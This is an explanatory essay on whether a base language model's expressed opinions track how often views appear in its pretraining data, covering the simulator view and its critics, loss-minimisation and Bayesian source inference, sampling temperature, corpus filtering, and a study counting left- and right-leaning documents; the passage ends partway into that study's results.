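# Do a language model's values mirror how often views appear in its pretraining data?

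## What base models are and what the simulator view says of them

A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Developers train it on a corpus, a very large body of mostly human writing, adjusting the network until its probabilities fit that writing. The corpus contains opinions on abortion, taxes, the treatment of animals and most other things that people argue about, and some opinions appear far more often than others. A natural guess is that the finished model reproduces these proportions. If nine in ten writers on a subject take one side, perhaps nine in ten of the model's answers do too.

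The guess has some theoretical support. According to the simulator view, a 2022 account of language models, a model fresh from this training has no opinions of its own and produces whatever continuation its corpus makes likely. Whether this view implies the nine-in-ten result and whether real models behave as it describes are separate questions, and both depend on how the network learns.

### Predicting the next token

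The network works on tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, or punctuation marks. Given the prompt "Capital punishment is", a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens assigns each one a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "a" gets 12 percent, "the" 6, "wrong" 3 and "justified" 1. Much of the probability goes to tokens that don't commit the sentence to a position. "Capital punishment is a", for example, can still turn into a condemnation, a defence or a remark about the law of Texas. The stance of a text, meaning its tendency to support or oppose a position, usually emerges over several tokens. To measure it, a researcher has to either read whole continuations or write a prompt that forces the choice into a single token, such as a multiple-choice question.

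Training needs no human labels, because the corpus supplies the answers. The sentence "Capital punishment is wrong" contains several exercises: predict "punishment" after "Capital", then "is" after "Capital punishment", then "wrong" after all three. On each exercise the network incurs a loss of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that in fact came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half costs 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6, while certainty in the right token costs nothing. Over a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ the loss is the sum

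L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

and an automatic procedure, gradient descent, changes the network's parameters little by little in the direction that lowers it. Nothing in the formula refers to truth or merit. A line from a court judgment and a line from an anonymous rant enter on the same terms, and a line that occurs a thousand times enters a thousand times, unless the developers strip out the duplicates first.

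Developers call this stage pretraining. Its scale was already large in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, the model that early discussion of the simulator view was mostly about. Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, writes that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from hundreds of billions of words of internet text and books. Her account appears in a symposium of nine philosophers, *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues.

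A program generates text from the network by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the network's probabilities, appends it to the prompt, and runs the network again on the longer text. Ten runs from "Capital punishment is" will normally give ten different continuations, and some may contradict others. If the program instead takes the most probable token at every step, every run gives the same text, and the less common continuations never appear even though the network still assigns them probability. A single continuation is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned about a contested question, and the whole spread of continuations is more informative.

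### Base models and assistants

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. Few people use one. Familiar chatbots are assistants, which developers make by post-training base models, or training them further on demonstrations of good answers, human preferences between answers, or other rewards.

When someone asks "Is capital punishment wrong?", an assistant treats the question as a request and replies, while a base model treats it as the opening of a document. The base model may supply an answer, but it may equally add nine more questions, as in an exam paper or survey, or start a forum thread in which two people quarrel, because each of these is a plausible continuation of the text.

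Post-training also changes which views a model expresses, so assistants are poor evidence of how pretraining data affects a model's values, and base models are the first place to look. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes one account of this change, the persona selection model, in which post-training keeps the base model's repertoire of characters but shifts the weight toward a helpful assistant. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) cites recent survey research finding that post-trained models answer in much the same way whichever identity the prompt gives them, and an earlier observation that base models come closer to the spread of answers among human respondents.

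### The simulator view

The view takes its name from "Simulators", an essay that the pseudonymous author janus posted in September 2022 while at the AI safety company Conjecture. Earlier writers on AI risk had sorted imagined future systems into agents that pursue a goal, oracles that answer questions truthfully, genies that carry out commands, and tools built for a particular job. GPT-3 could pass for any of these with the right prompt, but janus argued that none of them describes what its training aims at. For example, training doesn't aim at an oracle because it rewards predicting the realistic next token, even when that token is wrong because people usually make the same mistake.

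What training does aim at, according to janus, is conditional inference over the training distribution. The phrase is compact but the idea is fairly simple. Think of the corpus as a sample from all the texts that people might write. A prompt is then a piece of evidence about which sort of text is under way. "Capital punishment is" could open a school essay, an encyclopedia entry, a sermon or a newspaper column. An ideal predictor would weigh each kind of source k by how probable the prompt makes it, and average their continuations:

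p(next | prompt) = Σₖ p(next | k, prompt) · p(k | prompt).

By Bayes' rule, the weight p(k | prompt) grows with how common that kind of source is in the corpus and how likely such a source is to produce the prompt. If the prompt is changed to "After thirty years as a prison chaplain, I believe that capital punishment is", encyclopedias receive almost no weight. When the preceding text leaves the next token uncertain, spreading probability over the candidates lowers the average loss, because −log p is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster minimises it on average by stating the true probabilities.

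A real network can only approximate this. Nearly every prompt that a user types is absent from the corpus in that exact wording, so the network cannot look up what usually followed it and has to extend patterns from text that is similar in some respect. janus also worried that a corpus is a limited and perhaps biased sample. Many different rules could predict it equally well and still give different predictions for texts unlike any in it. Both points matter for opinions, because a newly worded question has no past continuations to count, and the network has to learn which texts count as similar.

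The essay's best-known distinction is between the simulator and its simulacra. The simulator is the rule that the network has learned for extending text. A simulacrum is something that appears in the text when the rule runs, such as a character, a narrator or a whole conversation. janus compared the rule to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pen in an exam, but if the student fails, we attribute the failure to the student. In the same way, if one run from the prompt produces a character who strongly opposes the death penalty and the next produces one who defends it, each view belongs to the character, and the rule that generated both has no position on the issue.

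*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates the point with the game of twenty questions. A human player chooses an object at the start, but a chatbot can play without choosing one, giving answers that fit its earlier ones while several objects remain possible until late in the game. On this account, the opening words of a text likewise leave many characters possible, and each further sentence rules some out. The paper adds that none of this implies that the network contains explicit representations of the characters.

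Janus drew from the distinction what the essay calls the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives, pursuing them well or badly, up to the limit of the model's own power. The argument combines the older orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go together with any goal, with the premise that an outside observer can in principle predict an agent without sharing its goals. It follows that the goals of the predicted agent do not constrain the predictor.

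In a footnote, janus limits the simulator thesis to networks that have actually learned to do what the prediction loss rewards. The thesis would not cover a network that training had given leanings of its own and that happened to score well on the corpus. This is a large condition for a claim about values, and only observing actual models can show how nearly they meet it.

Others had seen much of this in GPT-3 before the essay. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom the essay quotes, wrote in the 2020 symposium that GPT-3 does not look much like an agent and is more like "a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents." In the same symposium, Askell gave the example that if the prompt is "Hi, I'm Sarah and I like science", the model continues as Sarah and speaks well of science, but if the prompt introduces Bob, who thinks science is nonsense, it continues as Bob and speaks badly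 of it. Askell's explanation was that many different agents had written the training data. Another contributor, quoted in Princeton CITP's *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy*, put the mirror idea more bluntly, saying that when GPT-3 speaks, "it is only us speaking".

Askell's example fits the image of a chameleon better than that of a mirror. The same network, trained on one corpus, gives Sarah and Bob opposite opinions, so the share of pro-science text in that corpus cannot alone explain both answers.

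### What "a model's values" can mean

Recent work tends to attribute values to personas, the characters whose traits a model's text expresses. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents. A persona may write formally at work and casually to friends, but its values have to stay consistent. *Where is the Mind?* likewise uses the word only for stable profiles with broadly coherent beliefs and values, and allows that many characters a model plays are too fleeting to qualify. By either definition, a base model can express many sets of values, including those of both opponents and defenders of the death penalty, and none is obviously its own.

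Researchers can still measure regularities in a base model's output. Suppose a researcher samples a thousand continuations of "Capital punishment is" and of twenty paraphrases, and finds that 70 percent of those that take a side are opposed, with little variation between paraphrases. That is a fact about the model, and it needs an explanation. A model's values, in the sense that experiments can test, are measurable regularities of this kind in its value-laden answers. A country can be 60 percent in favour of a policy without having a mind of its own that favours it, and this working definition likewise leaves open whether the network holds the values it expresses.

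The definition requires some care with prompts. If a figure swings from 70 to 30 percent when the answer options change places, it mainly reflects their order, not a view on capital punishment. Any regularity is also specific to some range of prompts, so what a model produces after an anonymous opening may not resemble what it produces after the chaplain's.

### The dispute over the word "simulator"

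"Simulators" was widely read among AI safety researchers. In a later review, Oliver Habryka judged its core thesis wrong and complained that readers had drawn confident false conclusions from it, such as that a language model could never surpass the humans it simulates. Habryka takes a simulator to be something that predicts a system by learning how it changes from one moment to the next, then stepping it forward to the desired time. Habryka doubted that GPT-4 predicts text this way and saw no reason why the training loss should favour it.

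Habryka's main argument came from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023). *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* observes that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Anyone with a calculator can multiply two primes and write down the product followed by the two factors, but a reader who sees only the product must factor it to know what comes next. A predictor also has to anticipate the results sections of scientific papers, which report outcomes the researchers themselves may not have been able to foresee. A careless writer makes mistakes without trying, but a predictor has to work out which mistakes that writer will make. The task can therefore require more than human ability, and Yudkowsky thought it would be surprising if networks that became good at it ended up thinking as humans do. Habryka added a comparison with acting, much of which is not simulation of the character. An actor preparing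 a role reads about the period, solves problems with knowledge the character lacks, and then turns the solution into something the character might have said.

The argument about the ceiling looks sound, but it is less clear what follows for the networks that training produces. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post replied that a loss function determines what would earn a better score, and that this is a weak guide to what a system with limited computation will learn. The commenter also suggested that the way to predict a person's systematic errors with the least computation may often be to run something like the process that causes them. If so, prediction would still involve simulation in at least some cases.

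Most defenders of the essay dropped the disputed word but kept the essay's claims. Zack M. Davis agreed that language models are predictors and probably do not step a simulation forward internally, so he proposed the term "prediction objective" instead. He thought the distinction between the network and its characters still held, since the assistant that users talk to is itself a simulacrum. Habryka replied that most of the essay's sentences no longer make sense without the idea of stepping through time.

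Charlie Steiner addressed the ambiguity in a reply, writing that calling GPT a simulator describes how text is sampled. The text so far is the state of the simulated world, and the network encodes a learned rule for getting from one state to the next. The mistaken reading is that the network keeps an internal model of the physical Earth and runs it forward to predict what someone will type. On Steiner's reading, the term implies nothing about the network's internals.

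Habryka then asked what such a weak claim could predict, since AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, also looks ahead state by state. Steiner answered that nobody can give AlphaZero the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and have it continue in Carlsen's style. AlphaZero learned to play winning moves, and training pushes it toward one way of playing, whereas a language model learned to fit varied text, so its behaviour varies with the text it receives. This seems to be the substantive part of the simulator view, and Askell's Sarah and Bob display the same property.

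By the end, the two sides disagreed less than they had seemed to. Rohin Shah offered a rule of thumb that a base model will continue a text as the real-world process that most probably produced it would. Shah conceded that the rule fails if taken literally, because a person who knows two large primes can write them after their product, but the model can't recover them from the product alone. Habryka accepted that the rule would give reasonable predictions of behaviour, but objected that it more or less restates the training task. In a comment from the collection *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus said that the essay says mostly "obvious and uncontroversial things", and in another that predictors are simulators once a sampling loop is added. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly objects that the opposing slogan, next-token prediction, describes the system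 on only one level, and argues that on that level humans are predictors too, of their next sensations.

Nobody in the exchange denied that the loss rewards probabilities that fit the corpus, given the context, and this matters more for the question of frequency than the points in dispute. If two networks fit the corpus perfectly, they give "wrong" the same probability after "Capital punishment is", even if one models the writer's mind and the other relies on shortcuts that don't resemble a mind. Researchers can therefore test whether a model's values mirror the frequency of views by counting opinions in the corpus and sampling the model's answers, without deciding whether "simulation" is the right word. The internals could make a difference where the fit is imperfect or the corpus has little relevant text, because two networks that agree on familiar text may give different answers to a question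 that few people have discussed.

The dispute also leaves open which frequency the answers should follow. A view's overall frequency is its share of all the relevant text in the corpus, while its conditional frequency is its share of the text that resembles the prompt. Suppose that 60 percent of the corpus's text on capital punishment opposes it, but only 30 percent of the text written by police officers does. If a model prompted in the voice of a police officer answers in line with the officers' text, it is still reproducing its corpus, though a pollster who knew only the 60 percent figure would call it biased.

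## What the simulator view predicts about common and rare opinions

The simulator view makes its clearest prediction about an ideal network, one that has reached the lowest possible loss on its corpus. A little algebra on the loss formula gives the probability that such a network assigns to each opinion after any prompt. Real networks only approach this ideal, but it shows whether training pushes them toward an opinion's overall frequency or its conditional frequency.

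### The lowest possible loss

Take one point in a text. Let p(w) be the probability that a human writer who has got this far continues with token w, and let q(w) be the probability that the model gives that token. The model's average loss at this point is

−Σ p(w) log q(w) = −Σ p(w) log p(w) + Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)].

The term −Σ p(w) log p(w) is the entropy of the text. It measures how unpredictable the writers are and does not depend on the model. The remaining term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text, which is never negative. Because log x is at most x − 1, the negative of the divergence, Σ p(w) log [q(w) / p(w)], is at most Σ [q(w) − p(w)], which is at most zero. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) calls the divergence excess entropy and notes that on a large corpus no model can push its loss below the entropy. The divergence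 is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the writers', so the ideal model reproduces the conditional probabilities of its corpus.

Suppose that 62 percent of the writers who reach a certain point go on to favour a policy and 38 percent oppose it. A model that assigns 62 percent probability to support has an average loss of 0.664. Amplifying the majority view to 80 percent is a prediction error that raises the loss to 0.750, and the loss climbs steeply near certainty, reaching 1.756 at 99 percent.

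Errors about rare opinions add less to the training loss than errors about common ones. If 1 percent of writers hold a view and the model gives it a probability of 0.1 percent, the model understates the view tenfold, but the average loss rises by only 0.014. That is about a sixth of the increase from predicting 80 percent for a view that 62 percent hold. Training therefore does little to correct errors about rare views, and a network short of capacity is likely to lose accuracy on them first.

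A stance usually takes several tokens to express, but the same result holds. The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a model that gives every token the correct probability does the same for every whole continuation. The probabilities of the continuations that favour the policy, however they are worded, add up to the view's correct share.

No network reaches this minimum, but a weaker property may be enough. Suppose a model is right only 60 percent of the time on questions where it is 70 percent confident. Lowering its confidence in those cases would reduce its loss, so training should already have made the correction if it is easy to learn. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this reasoning on trivia and maths in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared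 the share of the most common answer with how often it was correct. In more than 650 evaluations of models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident, while base models that reasoned step by step through maths problems were underconfident.

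Calibration is only indirect evidence about opinions. It is averaged over many questions, so errors on individual questions can cancel, and trivia questions have right answers, whereas people hold a range of views on capital punishment. Still, a base model that habitually assigned 80 percent probability to views found in 62 percent of similar texts could lower its loss with one simple correction. If a base model systematically amplified common views, that would be evidence against the simulator view, at least on prompts that resemble its training text.

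### Inferring the source of the prompt

The ideal answer depends on the prompt through the average over kinds of source that janus's account implies. For a view v instead of a single next token, and with Bayes' rule written out, that average after a prompt x is

P(v | x) = Σₖ P(v | k, x) · P(k | x), where P(k | x) = πₖ P(x | k) / Σⱼ πⱼ P(x | j).

Here πₖ is the share of source k in the corpus, and P(x | k) is the probability that source k produces the prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used this average in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain how models pick up a task from examples in a prompt. *PICLe* (2024) applies it to personas.

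In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 documents about a policy, Source A wrote 700, and 80 percent of those favour the policy. Source B wrote the other 300, and 20 percent of those favour it. The prompt's wording occurs in 1 percent of A's documents and 5 percent of B's. Within each source, it is equally common in documents for and against the policy.

| | Documents | In favour | With the prompt's wording | Of those, in favour |
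|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 700 | 560 | 7 | 5.6 |
| Source B | 300 | 60 | 15 | 3.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 (62%) | 22 | 8.6 (39%) |

Overall, 62 percent of the documents favour the policy. Only about 39 percent of the 22 documents that contain the prompt's wording favour it, so the view that is in the minority overall is the more likely answer to this prompt.

The wording need not be very distinctive to have this effect. If the phrase is 7/3 (about 2.3) times as common in B's documents as in A's, the prediction is exactly 50 percent, and at higher ratios the minority view leads. A second, independent clue that is also five times as common in B would lower the prediction to about 25 percent. No evidence about the source can lower it below 20 percent, the share within B. In this corpus the ideal model can answer anywhere from 20 to 80 percent in favour, and it gives the overall figure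 of 62 percent only when the prompt carries no information about who is writing.

Training favours this inference because it lowers the loss. A model that always answered 62 percent would have an average loss of 0.664 on a document's stance. A model that could always tell A from B, and answered 80 or 20 percent accordingly, would have an average loss of 0.500. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) contains a similar calculation for sources that give either correct or random answers. A model that can tell which source it is reading can be certain of the answer when the source is correct, and spread its probability over the possible answers only when the source is random.

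Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, can perform such inference in small controlled tasks. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained networks of under three million parameters on puzzles whose exact probabilities they could calculate. In one puzzle, each sequence reveals a hidden one-to-one pairing of 20 symbols, one pair at a time. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such pairings, far too many to memorise. The ideal prediction for a new symbol gives equal probability to each unused partner, and the trained network put only 2.7 percent of its probability in the wrong place.

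Nobody can make the same check on ordinary language. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the result of Xie and colleagues has been proven only under specified assumptions, not for arbitrary prompts. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that as an assistant read statements typical of a persona, the weight on that persona in its internal state rose to an average of 0.96 across three personas. The weight moved in the predicted direction, but a pretrained model has no known starting weights for personas, so there was no correct figure to compare with the 0.96.

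The formula also predicts how opinions correlate. Suppose A and B also split 80–20 and 20–80 on a second policy, and that the two opinions are unrelated within each source. A document that favours one policy probably comes from A, so the ideal model gives a 74 percent chance that it favours the other. A model that treated each question separately and matched the overall frequency of each opinion would give 62 percent.

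Most comparisons of models with people look at one question at a time and would miss this difference. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) also examined the correlations between answers to different questions, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes, and ten demographic groups. It compared phi-3, a general-purpose model prompted to answer as a member of each group, with OpinionGPT, which its developers had fine-tuned on Reddit posts from such groups. OpinionGPT came closer to people's answers on single questions, while phi-3 came slightly closer on the correlations, though neither reproduced the human correlations. The result does not test the formula directly, because neither model is a plain base model.

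### Sampling and temperature

The model's 62 percent is a probability. The share of answers a user sees also depends on decoding, the procedure a program uses to pick tokens from the model's probabilities. Its main setting is the temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. As *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains, a temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities as they are, while a temperature near zero amounts to greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

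With two possible answers, sampling at temperature 1 gives 62 percent in favour. At temperature 0.5 this rises to 0.62² / (0.62² + 0.38²), or about 73 percent. At 0.2 it is 92 percent, and with greedy decoding it is 100 percent. The 39 percent that followed the more distinctive prompt becomes 29, 10 and 0 percent at the same settings. A researcher who decoded greedily would see only answers for the policy after one prompt and only answers against it after the other, although the learned probabilities differ by 23 points.

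This arithmetic is exact when a single token settles the stance, as in a multiple-choice answer. In free text, the program applies the temperature at every token, and the effect can reverse. If supporters divide equally among four opening words while all opponents use a different one, the opponents' word has a probability of 38 percent and each of the supporters' words has 15.5 percent. Greedy decoding then always picks the opponents' word, so it produces only opponents, although supporters are the majority.

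Sampling methods can also keep rare views from appearing at all. Even at temperature 1, a program occasionally draws a very improbable token, which can derail the text, so many programs exclude the least likely tokens. A common method, nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 95 percent. If 3 percent of texts express a view, and that view starts with a token that no other view starts with, the token may be excluded. The view will then never appear, even if the model has learned accurately how common it is.

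In practice, lower temperatures narrow the range of answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1 for simulated travellers choosing destinations, in six combinations of airport and persona. In all six, the spread of choices grew with temperature and the share of the five most popular destinations fell. But raising the temperature to 1 cannot restore variety missing from the learned probabilities. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tested a post-trained model that had also been through survey training. Going from greedy decoding to temperature 1 changed only 7.1 percent of its answers and barely widened their spread. Tests of frequency matching should therefore use the model's probabilities directly or sample at a temperature close to 1. Williams and colleagues drew 500 answers per question at 0.9, a temperature that would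 turn a 62 percent probability into about 63 percent.

### What counts as frequency

The two-source example used document counts. Researchers can also count tokens or training exposures (the number of times a model is trained on a text). A source's share of the data can differ widely depending on which measure they use. In the main training mix of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model with published training data, scientific PDFs make up about 2 percent of the documents but 13.6 percent of the tokens.

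The loss adds up over tokens and exposures, so a long document that appears five times has far more influence on the network than a short one that appears once. But the ideal prediction on a particular question depends on how often passages like the prompt appeared in training and what followed them. A book that states its verdict on capital punishment once, after 400 pages, supplies one such passage, while a page of forum comments may supply thirty.

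Developers also change the proportions before training begins. For Olmo 3, they started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, language, length and other features removed 84.6 percent of these, and removing copies and near-copies cut the remainder from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. The developers then sorted the remaining documents by topic and quality score, gave much more weight to science and software, and repeated the highest-scoring pages. In one example of their scheme, they drop the lowest-scoring 40 percent of pages on a topic and include the top 5 percent seven times. None of these steps sorts documents by opinion, but each will change a view's share of the data if its supporters and opponents write on different kinds of pages.

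Two reasonable recipes can treat the same text very differently. Suppose that 2,000 websites carry the same petition, so a researcher who counted the raw web would record 2,000 copies. The recipe for *K2-V2* (2025), another open model, repeats documents according to how many copies the web contains, and would give the petition a weight of 10. Olmo 3's recipe reduces the petition to one copy, then repeats or drops that copy according to its quality score, regardless of how many sites carried it.

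Some of a base model's training text does not come from people expressing views. After its main pretraining, Olmo 3 was trained on another 100 billion tokens in a stage its developers call midtraining, and the result still counts as a base model. More than half of those tokens are synthetic, and about 6 percent are examples of following instructions. A modern base model has therefore already been trained on some text in the style of an assistant.

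Whatever the unit, the share of text that supports a view can differ from the share of people who hold it. If nine people in ten support a custom, but each opponent writes twenty times as many documents about it as each supporter, only 31 percent of the documents will support it. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 2 billion people are still offline, and few of their views reach a web crawl in their own words. Olmo 3's filters keep only web pages that contain English.

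People who do write online can still be rare in the corpus. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 mostly English corpora for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Their classifier found it in as little as 0.007 percent of documents, and most of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to keep mainstream English associated with white Americans. Native speakers judged that many of the texts the classifier had picked out did not contain the variety. Some were lists of search terms and rappers' names, and some texts resembling the variety came from corporate social media accounts. A prompt written in African American Language would thus draw partly on text that no member of the community wrote, and the conditional frequency of a view in that text could be a poor guide to what the community thinks. *AboutMe* (2024) used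 the self-descriptions on websites to trace whose text is removed by quality filters, and found that occupation matters too.

### Why a real model may depart from the ideal

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives three reasons why a model cannot reach the ideal. Training stops before it finds the best parameters (optimisation), the corpus is a finite sample (statistics), and a network of a given size can represent only some functions (expressivity).

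A network with too little capacity to distinguish A's documents from B's has to treat them as one source, so it gives 62 percent where the ideal is 39. If it can distinguish them some of the time, its answer falls in between. The simulator view therefore predicts that a weak predictor will follow the overall frequency, and that a larger network should respond more to the prompt. A network can also respond too little to the prompt for other reasons. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models a network's belief in a persona as starting odds that examples in the prompt shift. In that model, the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, whereas an ideal reasoner would count every independent example in full.

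Networks also generalise from related text. Suppose that a corpus has twenty documents about a town's proposed water levy and millions about taxes. The network uses the same parameters for both, so its output about the levy will depend a good deal on the wider argument over taxes, and a count of the twenty documents will predict it badly. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this effect of related text, though for benchmark questions and not opinions. The researchers trained models from scratch on parts of one corpus, choosing documents whose words increasingly resembled those of seven benchmarks while holding the amount of training fixed. Accuracy on those benchmarks rose steadily as the match improved, by about 14 points per bit, but accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no trend.

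The conditional hypothesis is also vaguest here, because "text that resembles the prompt" could mean text on the same topic, in the same format, by the same sort of author, or all of these. A researcher who chose the comparison text after seeing the model's answers could nearly always find text that matched those answers. The hypothesis is testable only if the researcher chooses the comparison text beforehand, or controls the training data and so knows what it contains.

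Some prompts resemble nothing in the corpus. Xie and colleagues give the example of a prompt that says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". Biographies do not normally jump from one person's nationality to the next person's name, yet GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability. Their theorem explains how this can happen. In a simplified model of documents, the right source becomes the most probable as examples accumulate, provided it is present in the corpus and each example carries more information about the source than the odd format obscures.

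An opinion survey with lettered options may not meet these conditions. The closest texts in the corpus could be exam papers, where one letter is correct, so the model may answer as an answer key would rather than as a respondent would. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a network fits its corpus, is a poor guide to how it handles such prompts. In experiments by Xie and colleagues on an artificial corpus, larger networks handled prompts made of examples better than smaller networks with the same pretraining loss.

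### Predictions for each kind of study

A model might also follow neither frequency, for example because one side's text is easier to learn or because training left the network with a stable leaning that the counts do not explain. The hypotheses also predict different results on tests of coherence, since an average over many writers can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, as majorities of voters sometimes do.

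| Kind of study | Overall frequency | Conditional frequency | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count opinions in the corpus and sample the model | Answers match the count for the whole topic under every prompt | Answers match the count in text like the prompt, and change with it | Answers match neither count |
| Compare base models with surveyed populations | Answers lean toward the people who write most | Describing a group moves answers toward what text in that voice says | Answers lean in ways that no body of text explains |
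| Add text that expresses a view | Answers shift in proportion under all prompts | Answers shift mainly under prompts like the added text | Answers hardly shift, or shift out of proportion |
| Keep frequency fixed and change the presentation | No change | Change only where the text now resembles different prompts | Change even where the resemblance is the same |
| Test preferences for coherence | One set of preferences, possibly circular | Different preferences for different personas | One coherent set across personas |

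## Studies that count opinions in the corpus and compare them with the model

The most direct test is to count the opinions in a corpus, ask the model trained on it about the same issues, and compare the results. This requires access to the training data, which rules out nearly all commercial systems. Two research teams have run the test on political opinions, and both found that models tend to lean the same way as their corpora. That finding is probably correct, but it is weaker evidence that models match the frequency of views in their data than the reported correlations suggest.

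### Left-leaning and right-leaning documents

The larger of the two studies, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), covers three families of open models. Olmo 3 was trained on the Dolma corpus and then on a midtraining mix called Dolmino. Falcon 2 was trained on RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, and Pythia on the Pile, an older mix of web pages, books, papers and other text.

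These corpora are too large to classify in full, so the researchers drew uniform random samples, including 200,000 documents each from RefinedWeb and the Pile. Samples of this size seem large enough. In an earlier version of the study, which used the data behind Olmo 2, a sample of 100,000 documents from Dolma contained 4.1 percent left-leaning and 1.5 percent right-leaning text. In a separate sample of 200,000, the shares were 4.3 and 1.6 percent.

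Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each document as left, right or neutral. They were instructed to consider its partisan vocabulary (such as "death tax" or "estate tax"), the positions it takes, and what it covers or leaves out. If one label was neutral and the other was left or right, the left or right label was used. If one was left and the other right, Gemma's label was used.

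To check the labels, the researchers used articles from 94 of the most visited American news sites, which experts had rated on a seven-point scale from very left to very right. Each model alone labelled about 70 percent of the articles correctly. Most errors were partisan articles labelled neutral, and the models missed left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones. Qwen correctly identified 73 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 51 percent of the left-leaning ones, and Gemma's figures were similar. If the combined classifier has the same weakness on web text, it understates how far the corpora lean left. For example, if it identified 70 percent of right-leaning documents and 50 percent of left-leaning ones, a true ratio of 2.4 left-leaning documents to each right-leaning one would appear as about 1.7, ignoring false alarms.

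Even so, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.66 to 2.55 in the pretraining data and up to 6.28 in the post-training data. The earlier version, which used a different classifier and Olmo 2's data, gave factors from 2.3 to about 12. The leftward skew therefore looks reliable, but its size depends a good deal on the classifier and the dataset.

The neutral category mostly contains text with no politics in it, rather than moderate opinion. When Ceron and colleagues sorted 30,000 neutral documents by topic, the biggest groups were casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic. A group about government and elections contained 658 documents, about 2 percent.

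They also counted documents from news outlets that lean left or right, which needs no classifier for the leaning. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80 to 86 percent of these documents. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list, or 79 percent, lean left, so the result would have been nearly the same if every outlet had supplied the same number of documents.

### Eight policy issues

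A count of left and right says nothing about particular opinions, so the researchers also labelled the partisan documents for support or opposition on eight policy issues. For each issue they computed a stance score,

stance = (S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. The score runs from −1, if every document with a position is opposed, to +1, if every one is in favour. Documents without a position drop out.

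The stance labels are fairly accurate. The researchers evaluated two classifiers against human annotations of 200 documents per issue. Average precision (the share of labels that were correct) was 0.77 and 0.78, and average recall (the share of true cases found) was 0.88 and 0.84. Both classifiers had their lowest precision, 0.69, on law and order. These figures rest on few examples, since most of the 200 documents take no position. Depending on the issue, 11 to 40 support the policy and 8 to 28 oppose it.

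The table gives the counts for Dolma and the stance scores they imply. The last three columns show the share of counted documents on the left-leaning side in each of three corpora. The paper labels this Dolma data the version behind Olmo 2, so the figures for Olmo 3 may differ somewhat.

| Issue | Support (Dolma) | Oppose (Dolma) | Stance (Dolma) | Left share, Dolma | Left share, RefinedWeb | Left share, Pile |
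|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded welfare state | 1,427 | 438 | +0.53 | 77% | 68% | 68% |
| Open foreign policy | 859 | 534 | +0.23 | 62% | 61% | 59% |
| Environmental protection | 1,513 | 376 | +0.60 | 80% | 79% | 77% |
| Liberal society | 4,219 | 1,137 | +0.58 | 79% | 76% | 75% |
| Law and order | 1,310 | 1,774 | −0.15 | 58% | 57% | 58% |
| Liberal economic policy | 681 | 2,134 | −0.52 | 76% | 74% | 73% |
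| Restrictive financial policy | 363 | 1,289 | −0.56 | 78% | 71% | 73% |
| Restrictive migration policy | 413 | 588 | −0.17 | 59% | 54% | 54% |

The researchers asked each model to respond to 239 policy statements, each tied to one or more of the eight issues, and turned its answers into a stance score for each issue. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the model's eight scores and the eight scores for its corpus. A correlation of 1 means the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

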